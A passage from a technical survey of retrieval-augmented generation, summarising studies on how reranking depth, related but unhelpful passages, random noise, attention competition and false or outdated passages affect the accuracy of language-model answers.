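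In some HotpotQA runs, the generators scored lower when most of the sentences in the prompt were distractors than when they were given no sentences. On Wizard of Wikipedia, however, removing distractors when recall was low made the replies worse. The dataset's annotators could mark only one gold sentence per turn, so many of the sentences counted as distractors contain useful information.

Such incomplete labels can make a harmful ranker look perfect. Li and Ouyang removed the gold label from one sentence in each HotpotQA question, which lowered the average number of gold sentences from 2.4 to 1.4. A selector that picked only sentences still labeled gold had 100% precision, but it led to worse answers than no selection. A reranker tuned on such labels could drop needed passages without any sign of it in the ranking scores.

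The simulation drops and adds sentences at random, which makes its errors easier to handle in one respect than a real ranker's. A real ranker tends to lose evidence that is worded differently from the question and to keep the distractors that most resemble the question.

The models are also old. Mistral 7B Instruct dates from 2023 and the other two from 2024, and today's leading generators are much stronger. These newer models might behave like GPT-4o-mini and depend mainly on recall, though Li and Ouyang caution that even a leading model can behave like a weak one if the task is hard and noisy enough.

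A newer experiment supports that caution. Chen and colleagues also used NoLiMa, a test in which one fact is hidden in 32,000 tokens of book text and the question shares no key terms with it. Gemma 3 12B answered 95.1% of the questions correctly when it received only the evidence, and 22.2% when it received the full text. Both inputs contained the evidence, so recall was perfect in both cases. With a drop of about 73 points, this 2025 model looks more like Mistral than GPT-4o-mini, though the evidence made up less than a thousandth of the text, a far smaller share than in HotpotQA.

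Rerankers didn't close the gap. When limited to 30% of the text, a cross-encoder kept the evidence in only 50.7% of cases, and accuracy was 21.5%, about the same as with no selection. A lighter scorer that used stored sentence vectors kept the evidence in 86.1% of cases but raised accuracy only to 31.5%. Keeping the evidence is not enough on a task like this, because the prompt still contains thousands of tokens of other text.

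### Recall of neighbours is not recall of evidence

In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026) report that answers barely changed when search recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4. Search recall is the share of the true k nearest passages that a search returns, whether or not those passages answer the question, so this result does not contradict the importance of retrieving the passages an answer needs. Engineers use this measure to judge approximate nearest neighbour (ANN) indexes, which most systems use because comparing a question with every vector in a large collection is slow. An ANN index checks only some of the vectors and may miss a few of the closest.

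Because good indexes miss very little, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis created the misses artificially. For a recall of 0.4 with k = 10, they replaced six of the ten nearest passages with the passages at ranks 11 to 16. Llama 3.1 8B then answered from the resulting ten. On HotpotQA, a language-model judge's average grade stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10 at every level of recall. BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token through embeddings, varied by at most 1.2%. The similarity between whole-answer embeddings varied by up to 5.1%, but it was highest at a recall of 0.6, so it did not fall steadily as recall fell. Results on four other datasets were similar.

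The replacement passages were almost as close to the question as the ones they replaced. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis measure this with the inverse distance ratio:

1/Ratio@k = k / (d̃₁/d₁ + d̃₂/d₂ + … + d̃ₖ/dₖ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the question to its i-th nearest passage, and d̃ᵢ is the distance to the i-th passage the index returned. A ratio of 1 means the returned passages are as close as the true neighbours. The ratio never fell below 0.93 on any dataset, even at a recall of 0.4.

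Suppose a question has only one relevant passage, ranked third among its ten nearest neighbours. If an index misses six of the other nine, neighbour recall is 0.4, but evidence recall is 1 because the relevant passage is still in the prompt. If it misses only the relevant passage, neighbour recall is 0.9 and evidence recall is 0. The two results are compatible because the study varied neighbour recall, while Li and Ouyang varied evidence recall.

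The answer scores may also be too coarse to show a loss. An embedding-based score can give a wrong answer most of the credit for a right one when the two are similar phrases, such as "the Irish Sea" and "the English Channel". The average grade above 9 also suggests a lenient judge. With all the evidence in the prompt, the same Llama model matched the HotpotQA reference exactly on only 37% of Li and Ouyang's questions, with an F1 of 0.545, although exact match is a strict test and the two studies used different questions. On two of the five datasets, the reference was the model's own answer at full recall, so those scores measure whether answers stay the same, not whether they are correct.

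In the study, reaching a neighbour recall of 0.95 took 1.9 to 9.4 times as many distance calculations, depending on the index, as reaching 0.95 on the distance ratio. People who tune vector indexes may gain nothing from that extra work if the passages it finds are no more useful than the near misses.

### Too many candidates for the reranker

An obvious remedy for lost evidence is to give the reranker a longer list. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested this with lists that reached 5,000 documents or more, where 100 or 1,000 is typical. They combined three retrievers with four rerankers on five academic datasets. They also tested three sets of business documents, where they left out one reranker for legal reasons. For each combination, they compared recall in the top ten before and after reranking.

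| Result | Academic (60 combinations) | Business (27 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking helped at some list length | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It helped, and never hurt at any length | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It helped, and the longest list was best | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It helped, but the longest list was worse than no reranking | 53.3% | 44.4% |

Reranking a short list nearly always helped. With the longest list, 44 of the 75 combinations that had gained from reranking did worse than the retriever alone. Jacob and colleagues checked whether the rerankers had found good documents that the labels missed, and concluded that they had not. The rerankers had instead given very high scores to some documents with no visible connection to the query, which the paper calls "phantom hits". For a query about lactate levels in Gabonese children with a rare syndrome, the reranker moved a text about a mouse model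 of cancer and a combined sink and dishwasher from 4,616th place to fourth, while the relevant document fell from sixth place to 34th. With a cut-off of ten, the generator would have received the irrelevant text but not the relevant document.

Every extra candidate is another chance for the reranker to wrongly give an irrelevant document a very high score. Suppose this happens to one irrelevant document in a thousand. A list of 100 will seldom contain such a document, but a list of 5,000 will contain about five, enough to fill half of the top ten.

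Jacob and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Training a reranker takes a lot of compute, so developers use few irrelevant examples, usually taken from a retriever's top results. In one case they cite, the developers trained an embedding model with 16,384 random irrelevant documents per query and the matching reranker with four. Training like this gives a reranker few examples of documents that are plainly off the subject.

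Jacob and colleagues found one type of reranker whose recall kept rising as the list grew to 1,000 documents, the longest they tried with this method. They had GPT-4o-mini order 20 documents at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at each step, but they considered this too slow for practical use. They also found steady gains from reranking on the business documents when BM25 supplied the list. Those gains are due more to BM25's weakness than to the quality of the rerankers, since the better embedding model alone had about 1.5 times BM25's recall on those documents.

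Later studies also find a limit, though its position varies. Huo (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, found that many queries have a best list length, beyond which results level off or get worse. Choosing that length for each query would improve rankings by more than 7% with lists a fifth as long. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the system already knows the best length. At ordinary lengths the choice may hardly matter. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for matching social media posts to scientific papers, reports only small differences between lists of 20 and 100 candidates, with 50 the best.

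Most of these results concern rankings, but two studies also measured the effect on answers. *EncouRAGe* (2025) varied how many candidates were reranked for each passage passed on. In most of its tests, answer scores stopped improving at about three candidates per passage, though rankings kept improving. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that answer quality stopped improving or declined beyond about 30 reranked documents on one dataset and 40 on HotpotQA. Its reranker processed all the documents at once, and the paper suggests that the long input made it less accurate. If so, GPT-4o-mini may have handled 1,000 documents because it processed only 20 at a time.

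A shorter list of passages helps only if the evidence is still on it. In the NoLiMa tests, Chen and colleagues used their light scorer to filter the candidates before the cross-encoder ranked them. The share of cases in which the cross-encoder kept the evidence rose from 50.7% to 72.5%, and accuracy rose from 21.5% to 28.5%. With BM25 as the first filter, the results got worse. But the light scorer alone kept the evidence in 86.1% of cases and reached 31.5% accuracy, so adding the slower, supposedly more accurate cross-encoder lost evidence that the light scorer had already found.

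Long documents can cause the same loss even in a short list. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested rerankers on the top 20 results for searches over long German texts. When the rerankers received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, they all produced worse rankings than BM25 alone. With 8,192 tokens, reranking improved even a strong first ranking. The answer can be anywhere in a long document, and if it comes after the cutoff, the reranker can't use it to rank the document.

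### What else helps once a strong reranker is in place

Developers have many other ways to improve retrieval, but most published gains were measured on systems with weaker components. In *Beyond the Reranker*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tested eight methods on a shared system to see which still help alongside a strong cross-encoder. They built HetDocQA, a benchmark that mixes code, tables, scientific PDFs and prose in one collection, and used the more uniform MuSiQue and QASPER for comparison. They also corrected for multiple comparisons, because with eight methods, a useless one could easily appear to help by chance.

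The reranker accounted for most of the system's quality, and only two other methods reliably improved it. They were query expansion, which adds terms or alternative wordings to the user's question, and SSCC, the study's own method, which sets a separate acceptance threshold for each source of scores. SSCC helped only on the mixed collection. Summarizing groups of documents, linking documents, choosing a search method for each query, and merging several rankings gave no reliable gain. HetDocQA's labels mark which stretches of text are relevant, so its results measure retrieval more directly than answer quality.

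*Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) found the same pattern for a popular way of preparing documents, in which a language model writes extra context for each chunk before indexing. On the Qasper dataset, this context added 5.5 points of recall over a prefix that needs no language model when the system combined BM25 with embeddings, but only 0.4 points when the system also used a reranker. A stronger embedding model with the model-free prefix beat the combined system with model-written context by 5.5 points.

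Query expansion may be an exception because it can bring in passages that the original wording missed. *Better Together* (2026) tested several ways of rewriting the question on a system that already had a cross-encoder. The rewritten questions helped mainly because they found different passages than the original did, not because any one of them was a better query. Finding more passages is not enough by itself, though. In tests by Singh and colleagues, following links between documents also lengthened the candidate list but gave no reliable gain. This is probably because a longer list raises the best result a reranker could achieve, but only a strong reranker comes close to it (*HyperRAG*, 2025).

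## When a related but unhelpful passage is ranked high

A generator can have the right passage in its prompt and still answer from another one. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, was asked when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. Its prompt included two passages from the same Wikipedia article. One contained the answer, April 2005, and the other gave September 29, 2007, the date the channel began showing a later English version. The model answered "September 29, 2007".

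Because no evidence is missing here, the second passage lowers only one rate in the earlier formula, the use rate. The example comes from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a way to measure how strongly a passage misleads a model.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues give a model one question and one passage that does not contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect (DE) of passage p for question q is the probability that the model does anything else:

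DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The researchers compute a passage's distracting effect by putting NO-RESPONSE in place of the answer, running the model once over the whole text, and taking the probability the model gives to the first token of NO-RESPONSE. The distracting effect is one minus this probability, so if the probability is 0.1 after the English Channel passage, that passage has an effect of 0.9. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. A hard distractor scores above 0.8 and a weak one below 0.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, 72% of the passages fell into one of these two ranges.

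The test only makes sense for passages that lack the answer, so Amiraz and colleagues removed every passage that contained the reference answer as text or from which a separate model could infer it.

They also considered comparing the model's answers with and without the passage, and adding the passage to a prompt that already contains a relevant one. Both tests are closer to normal use, but they need extra passages or assumptions about what the model already knows. The simpler score covers each passage alone, so it does not measure the passage's effect when it appears beside the right evidence or other distractors.

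The score also counts every reply except NO-RESPONSE as distraction. A model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from parametric knowledge gets a high score, and so does one that declines in different words. Falcon 3 3B had very high scores partly because it often failed to abstain when told to. For this reason, Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, because a model's tendency to answer from parametric knowledge should raise the scores of all those passages by a similar amount.

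### Why better rankers select more distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia for 4,700 questions from four datasets, using an embedding retriever, and reranked the top 20 results with a cross-encoder. The average distracting effect of irrelevant passages was greater at higher ranks. Reranking raised this average further in the top five positions, which are the most likely to reach the generator.

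A ranker scores how well a passage fits a question, so a passage that scores highly without containing the answer usually matches the question in other ways, such as the subject, the event and the kind of fact. The *One Piece* passage about 2007, for example, has the right series, the right channel and a date. A good reranker removes passages that merely share words with the question, so the irrelevant passages left near the top are those that look most like an answer.

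Passages written by a language model support this explanation. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractor. Passages that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting. The most distracting type, on average, presented a wrong answer as an uncertain claim, for example that the Pyramids "may have been built" in a certain way. A passage seems to distract more by offering a possible answer than by being on the right subject.

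The "phantom hits" that Jacob and colleagues found in very long candidate lists are a different mistake, because these passages are plainly off-topic. Such a passage takes up a place in the prompt but probably misleads the generator less than a related but unhelpful one. Amiraz and colleagues reranked only 20 passages, all already close to the question.

Changing the generator may not help much, because the same passages tended to mislead all seven models in the study. The models came from three families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller ones were easier to distract, but the more distracting passages were largely the same for every model. The 2007 passage about *One Piece*, for example, had a distracting effect of 1.0 on all seven. The models all date from 2024, so this pattern may be weaker for models trained in other ways.

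An earlier study found a similar problem with stronger retrievers. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave four generators a growing number of passages from either E5, an embedding retriever, or BM25. On Natural Questions, E5 had a recall of 0.90 in the top 40 passages, compared with 0.73 for BM25. But as the number of E5 passages grew, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply, whereas with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

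To isolate the effect of the irrelevant passages, Jin and colleagues then kept one gold passage in every prompt and varied the rest. They took the other passages from the retrievers E5, BM25 or Contriever, or at random from the collection, and shuffled the order. E5's irrelevant passages did more harm than BM25's or the random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, performed well with random passages but still lost accuracy with retrieved ones.

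One of their questions asks when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria. E5's top irrelevant passage says this wind arrives in the south in February and reaches the north in June. A model could easily answer "between February and June", but the reference answer is "Till September". For the same question, BM25 returned passages about the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom, and random sampling returned one about a church in Ireland.

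The example also shows how hard it is to label passages as irrelevant. BM25's first result describes a wet season in south-eastern Nigeria from May to September and mentions south-west winds that bring heavy rain. Jin and colleagues label it "Not Related", although it comes close to the reference answer. They excluded passages from their negatives only if they contained the exact answer text, so some of the negatives may have helped the generator.

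E5 had higher precision than BM25 at every number of passages, yet adding its results hurt the generators' performance more. Precision can therefore be misleading. This doesn't make BM25 the better choice, since it misses the evidence much more often.

### One distractor beside the right passage

Amiraz and colleagues also tested whether a high distracting effect matters when the evidence is in the prompt. They gave each generator the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions, either alone or with one distractor. The order of two passages can affect the answer, so they averaged the results over both orders. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

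| Generator | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
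| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

One hard distractor lowered scores by about 6 to 11 points. The largest model lost the least, but only 0.8 points less than Llama 3.1 8B, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. In this family of models, increasing scale alone did little to reduce the loss.

With a fixed cut-off, the ranking often determines whether the model receives a weak distractor or a hard one. The difference between the two was 4.9 points for Llama 3.3 70B and between 6 and 8 points for the other models. The earlier swap of the British Cycling passage for the English Channel passage could have an effect of this size, even though it changed none of the ranking measures.

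The true harm could be larger than measured. Amiraz and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere, so a model that gives both the right date and the wrong one gets full credit. A typical prompt can also contain several distractors. Amiraz and colleagues expect distractors to cause more errors when the right passage is missing, because the generator then has only its parametric knowledge to counter them.

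In another of their examples, the question is "What movie has the song on the road again?" and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The relevant passage explains that the film's executive producer asked Willie Nelson to write the song for the soundtrack. The distractor describes a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, the small model Falcon 3 3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

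The same model answered correctly with a different distractor. That passage also mentions Nelson and names two films, *The Soldier* and *Brokeback Mountain*, but it connects them to other songs, whereas the harmful passage connects a wrong title to the song in the question. A film title alone was evidently not enough to mislead the model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both distractors, so the example doesn't show that a search would find such a passage. The harmful one strongly distracted only the three smallest models, with a distracting effect of 1.0 for Falcon 3 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B. The effect was 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. The *One Piece* passage is better evidence of a practical danger, because a retriever and reranker selected it from Wikipedia and it misled every model when tested alone. Amiraz and colleagues later used both generated and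 retrieved passages to train more resistant generators, a remedy which a later section discusses.

### Does random text help?

Before researchers measured distraction on a scale, they mostly compared related passages with random ones. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Power of Noise*, which became known for the surprising claim that random text can improve answers. They took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, placed the gold passage directly before each question, and added either high-ranking passages without the answer or random Wikipedia passages. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy in per cent.

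| Passages added to the gold passage | Related passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 39.7 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

A single related but unhelpful passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 14 points. A retriever trained specifically to separate relevant passages from near misses did not reduce the harm. One distractor from that retriever lowered accuracy to 40.7%, slightly below the 42.8% in the table.

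The results for random passages are less dramatic than claimed. Adding one random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 8 points, and adding more mostly made up for that loss. At best, its accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with the gold passage alone. When the random passages were between the gold passage and the question, accuracy never recovered. MPT improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon 7B got worse.

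The best-known figure, an improvement of "up to 35%", comes from a different test, in which the gold passage was not guaranteed to be included. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% after the researchers added 15 random ones, a gain of less than seven percentage points from a very low starting point. Even adding text from Reddit or strings of random words helped in this test.

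Cuconasu and colleagues could only guess at the reason. They found that random passages tripled the entropy of the model's attention, meaning it spread its attention more evenly over the prompt. Earlier research had linked very low entropy to poor output, so the random passages might have helped by keeping entropy from falling too low.

The test conditions now look like a better explanation. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and then changed the setup one step at a time. The original experiment used models compressed to 4-bit numbers and stopped every answer after 15 tokens. It also gave chat models the prompt as raw text, without the formatting they had learned in training. Models were instructed to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer.

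Mazuryk and colleagues restored the chat formatting, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictive instructions. Accuracy without random text improved, so adding random text helped Llama 3 8B much less and no longer helped several other newer models. They also found that many of the original wrong answers were cut off or malformed. Random passages may therefore have changed the form of the answers more than the model's ability to find the evidence.

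Other studies also suggest that adding random text is not a dependable way to improve answers. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024), adding passages from any tenth of the similarity range to the gold passages made the answers less correct. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) found a type of noise that helped, but it improved average accuracy by only 3.32% for one model and 1.65% for another.

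### How passages compete for attention

For each token of its answer, a language model uses components called attention heads to score the tokens already in the prompt. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, so one passage can gain attention only if others lose some. Because softmax is exponential, a passage that scores almost as high as the evidence gets a large share, while one that scores far lower gets almost nothing.

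In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) illustrate this with a score of 9 for the gold passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. Suppose the prompt contains the gold passage and 100 others, of which h are hard distractors. If we treat each passage as a single item, the gold passage receives this share of the attention:

share = e⁹ / (e⁹ + h · e⁸ + (100 − h) · e¹)

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Share of attention on the gold passage |
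|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The first few hard distractors take most of the attention, so the rest can take little more. Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in real models and found that hard distractors score close to the gold passage. To see whether answers followed the same pattern, they filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and other text, and varied the share of hard distractors in that text from zero to 100%. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one version of Natural Questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm.

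In a prompt that long, though, 10% is about a hundred passages, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the first one or two. The older results for Llama 2 do cover the first few passages, and they follow a similar pattern. The first related passage lowered the score by 13.6 points, and the next 17 together lowered it by only 5 more.

If the first few distractors cause most of the damage, removing half of them all will not help much. Gao and colleagues found that filtering improved answers mainly by shortening the prompt. Removing hard distractors had a large further benefit only when almost none were left.

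### Records that are easy to confuse

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) describe the same competition as a matter of chance in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Suppose the evidence cannot score above a certain level, while the scores of the distractors vary at random. Each extra distractor is then another chance for one of them to score high enough to take the attention that the evidence needs. With N distractors, accuracy has an upper limit:

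accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · rᴺ

Here a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach when the evidence gets too little attention, and r is the probability that any one distractor scores too low to cause this. If a₀ is 0.2 and r is 0.99, the limit is 0.96 with five distractors and 0.49 with a hundred. To keep accuracy from falling as N grows, the evidence's lead over the typical distractor must grow roughly with √(log N). In practice, N should include only passages similar enough to compete with the evidence, so a long prompt of unrelated text may do no harm.

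The proof assumes that the distractors' scores are independent and follow a normal distribution. Ghaffari and colleagues checked this in two small open models and found that the scores did not fit the distribution exactly, though the highest ones were mostly close to the predicted size. The prompts contained only ordinary filler, and Gemma 3 4B answered every question correctly, so the check doesn't connect high attention on a distractor with a wrong answer.

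They tested the effect on answers separately. In one experiment, a model had to find a single fact, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, among 300 short records. The other records were unrelated notes, different facts about the same fictional world, or records of the castles of characters with either other names or the same surname. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

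| Other records in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated notes | 100 | 100 |
| Same world, different kind of fact | 100 | 100 |
| Same sentence pattern, different names | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| Same sentence pattern, same surname | 100 | 98.3 |

Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a shared format does more harm than similar names, but the evidence is weak. Claude's drop comes from four wrong answers out of 36, after more than a third of all its calls had failed, and GPT-4.1 gave only two wrong answers out of 60. The records with the same surname also shared the sentence pattern, so they should have done at least as much harm if the pattern were the main cause.

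A second experiment seems to show much greater harm. Gemma 3 4B had to find a secret code in a prompt with 50 other sentences. The researchers replaced some of those sentences with decoys, each of which repeated the sentence with the code but gave a different number. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows how often a model would be right if it picked one of the codes at random.

| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
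|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of 15 trials each | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice among the codes | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

The two rows are very close. If the sentences differ only in the number, nothing in the prompt identifies the right code, so a reader could do little better than guess. The experiment therefore measures the effect of contradictory evidence more than a failure of attention. Gemma made no mistakes when the decoys had the same format but a distinguishing label, such as "backup code". It also made none with 400 sentences of ordinary filler.

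In a third experiment, which is closer to a real RAG system, GPT-4.1 answered the same 100 HotpotQA questions with prompts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. The researchers compared the full prompt with a version in which BM25 kept only 16 passages. Lengthening the full prompt to 32,000 tokens, or about 230 passages, did not measurably hurt the answers, but exact match fell from 66% at 4,000 tokens to 57% at 512,000.

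When BM25 cut the longest prompt to 16 passages, it kept all the evidence for 79 of the 100 questions. On those 79, exact match was 70.9% with the short prompt and 59.5% with the full one. Both prompts contained the evidence, so the roughly 3,700 other passages must account for the difference, through their content, their length or both. But BM25 lost some of the evidence for the remaining 21 questions, and the overall gain was only two points. Keeping 192 passages instead of 16 reduced these losses and raised the gain to seven points, although with 100 questions the true gain could be close to zero.

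### How evidence reaches the answer

Attention shares show which passages a model draws on, but not what it does with them afterwards. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* using circuit tracing, which estimates how much each internal part of a model contributes to its output. For each answer, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes stand for tokens at different layers of the model and whose links show how strongly one node influenced another.

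They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets with multi-passage questions. In the graphs of correct answers, information passed through longer chains of steps, nodes had more links, and influence was spread over many nodes, whereas a few nodes dominated the graphs of wrong answers. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 18 of 32, where the model combines information from different parts of the prompt. Qwen 3 8B showed similar differences.

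These are correlations, and question difficulty could explain some of them, since an easy question might produce both a well-connected graph and a correct answer. Guo and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 667 MuSiQue questions whose prompts deliberately mixed supporting passages with unhelpful ones. When the answer was correct, the question's tokens influenced each other more strongly in the first eight layers. When it was wrong, the question had a stronger early link to parts of the answer that came from the passages. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model matching the question to similar text before it has interpreted the question.

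They then changed the model's attention without retraining it. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved passages by 0.5. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the answer generated so far by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is stronger evidence than the graphs alone because it shows that changing how the model processes a prompt can correct some answers while the passages stay the same.

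It is less clear that the change makes the model resist distractors, because neither of the two published examples shows an error caused by a misleading passage. In one, the model had to name the character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model named the singer, Tim McGraw, and the modified one named the character, James Canter. In the other, the unmodified model replied that the passages did not mention the date, while the modified one worked it out. The change may have helped the model finish multi-step questions, and Guo and colleagues report no comparison with prompts that contain only supporting passages.

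A simpler process may also contribute to distraction. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even if they are irrelevant to the question, which the study calls contextual entrainment. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, and switching off a particular set of attention heads greatly reduced the effect. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the same tendency for whole sentences and found that it changes the opinions models express as well as their factual answers. This tendency could partly explain why Falcon 3 3B repeated the title *Smokey and the Bandit II* from a passage that called the connection a misconception.

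## When a false, outdated or planted passage is ranked high

The distractors in the last section did not contain the answer to the question. A false passage gives a wrong answer, and a ranker has little basis for telling such a passage from a true one. Suppose someone asks what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, and the collection contains these three sentences.

| Sentence | True? | Answers the question? |
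|---|---|---|
| On 1 January 2015, California's minimum wage was $9.00 an hour. | Yes | Yes, correctly |
| On 1 January 2015, California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour. | No | Yes, wrongly |
| On 1 January 2016, California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour. | Yes | No |

The question contains neither amount, so BM25 gives the first two sentences the same score. An embedding retriever or a cross-encoder may score them slightly differently, but the difference is unrelated to which sentence is true unless the model happened to learn the wage in training. The third sentence is like the *One Piece* passage, which gave a true date for a different broadcast.

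Some systems therefore score credibility separately from relevance. In tests, one of them, *ReliableRAG* (2026), gave high credibility scores to most Wikipedia passages but also to some passages with planted misinformation, perhaps because parts of them were correct.

On the open web, outdated passages seem to be a more common problem than false ones. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had annotators read the top Google results for 458 queries. Outdated information caused conflicts among the results for 62 queries, while misinformation caused them for only five. The queries came from datasets prone to conflict, so these counts don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary searches. Search engines also try to demote misleading pages, which a company's own search system may not do.

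### How a generator settles a conflict

The right response depends on why the passages disagree. Cattan and colleagues expect a model to use the newest figure when the others are outdated, ignore misinformation, and report both sides when experts disagree. With an ordinary prompt, the models they tested responded as expected to 59–68% of the queries. When the prompt named the type of conflict, this rose to 88–91%.

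When a query had a single correct answer, about nine in ten responses included it. Most of the poor responses were not plainly wrong. For example, when asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model gave the correct date, 4 April 2017, but added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", which came from an inaccurate source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, cite earlier findings that models choosing between passages favour those that are more relevant to the question, agree with their parametric knowledge, repeat what other passages say, or come from a language model. To test the influence of the source, they showed 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, place or organisation that differed in one value, and measured how naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer.

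The models generally favoured information from governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. When the prompt named no sources, it gave no reason to choose one conflicting value over the other, yet at least six of the models gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability below 3%.

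A passage can also conflict with the generator's parametric knowledge. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that detects this by having the generator answer once with the passages and once without. If the answers differ, the system follows the passages. This rule works when the generator's knowledge is out of date, but it produces an error when the passage is false.

### A false passage beside the right one

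*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a misleading passage makes a model give up a correct answer. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three short passages like the sentences about California: a correct one, a false one, and a true one about a different date, place or entity. The last two point to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and, for each one, counted only the questions it answered correctly without any passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

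| Passages in the prompt | True, but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage only | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage, then misleading passage | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage, then correct passage | 1.4% | 38.1% |

A model can accept both a true passage about 2015 and a true passage about 2016, because they are compatible. When a false passage contradicted the correct one, the models followed whichever came first much more often. In this test the passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to it. The next section covers order effects in general.

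In a separate check on 200 questions, the models detected that the passage was about something else in 62% of cases. Even in those cases, when they answered with that passage alone, they chose the wrong answer for 20% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

The very low rates for true passages seem to conflict with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that one hard distractor beside the gold passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, but the tests differed. Wang and colleagues used only questions the models already knew, and single statements that named their date or place explicitly. In a full Wikipedia passage, it can be much harder to see that a date belongs to a different broadcast.

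None of the six models reasoned before answering, and much stronger ones now exist. Within the Qwen 3 family, though, the larger model was no harder to mislead. The false passage alone misled the 8-billion-parameter model on 64% of the questions whose answers it had known, and the 32-billion-parameter model on 85%. The larger model had known more of the answers, so the two percentages are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

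### Rerankers and superseded text

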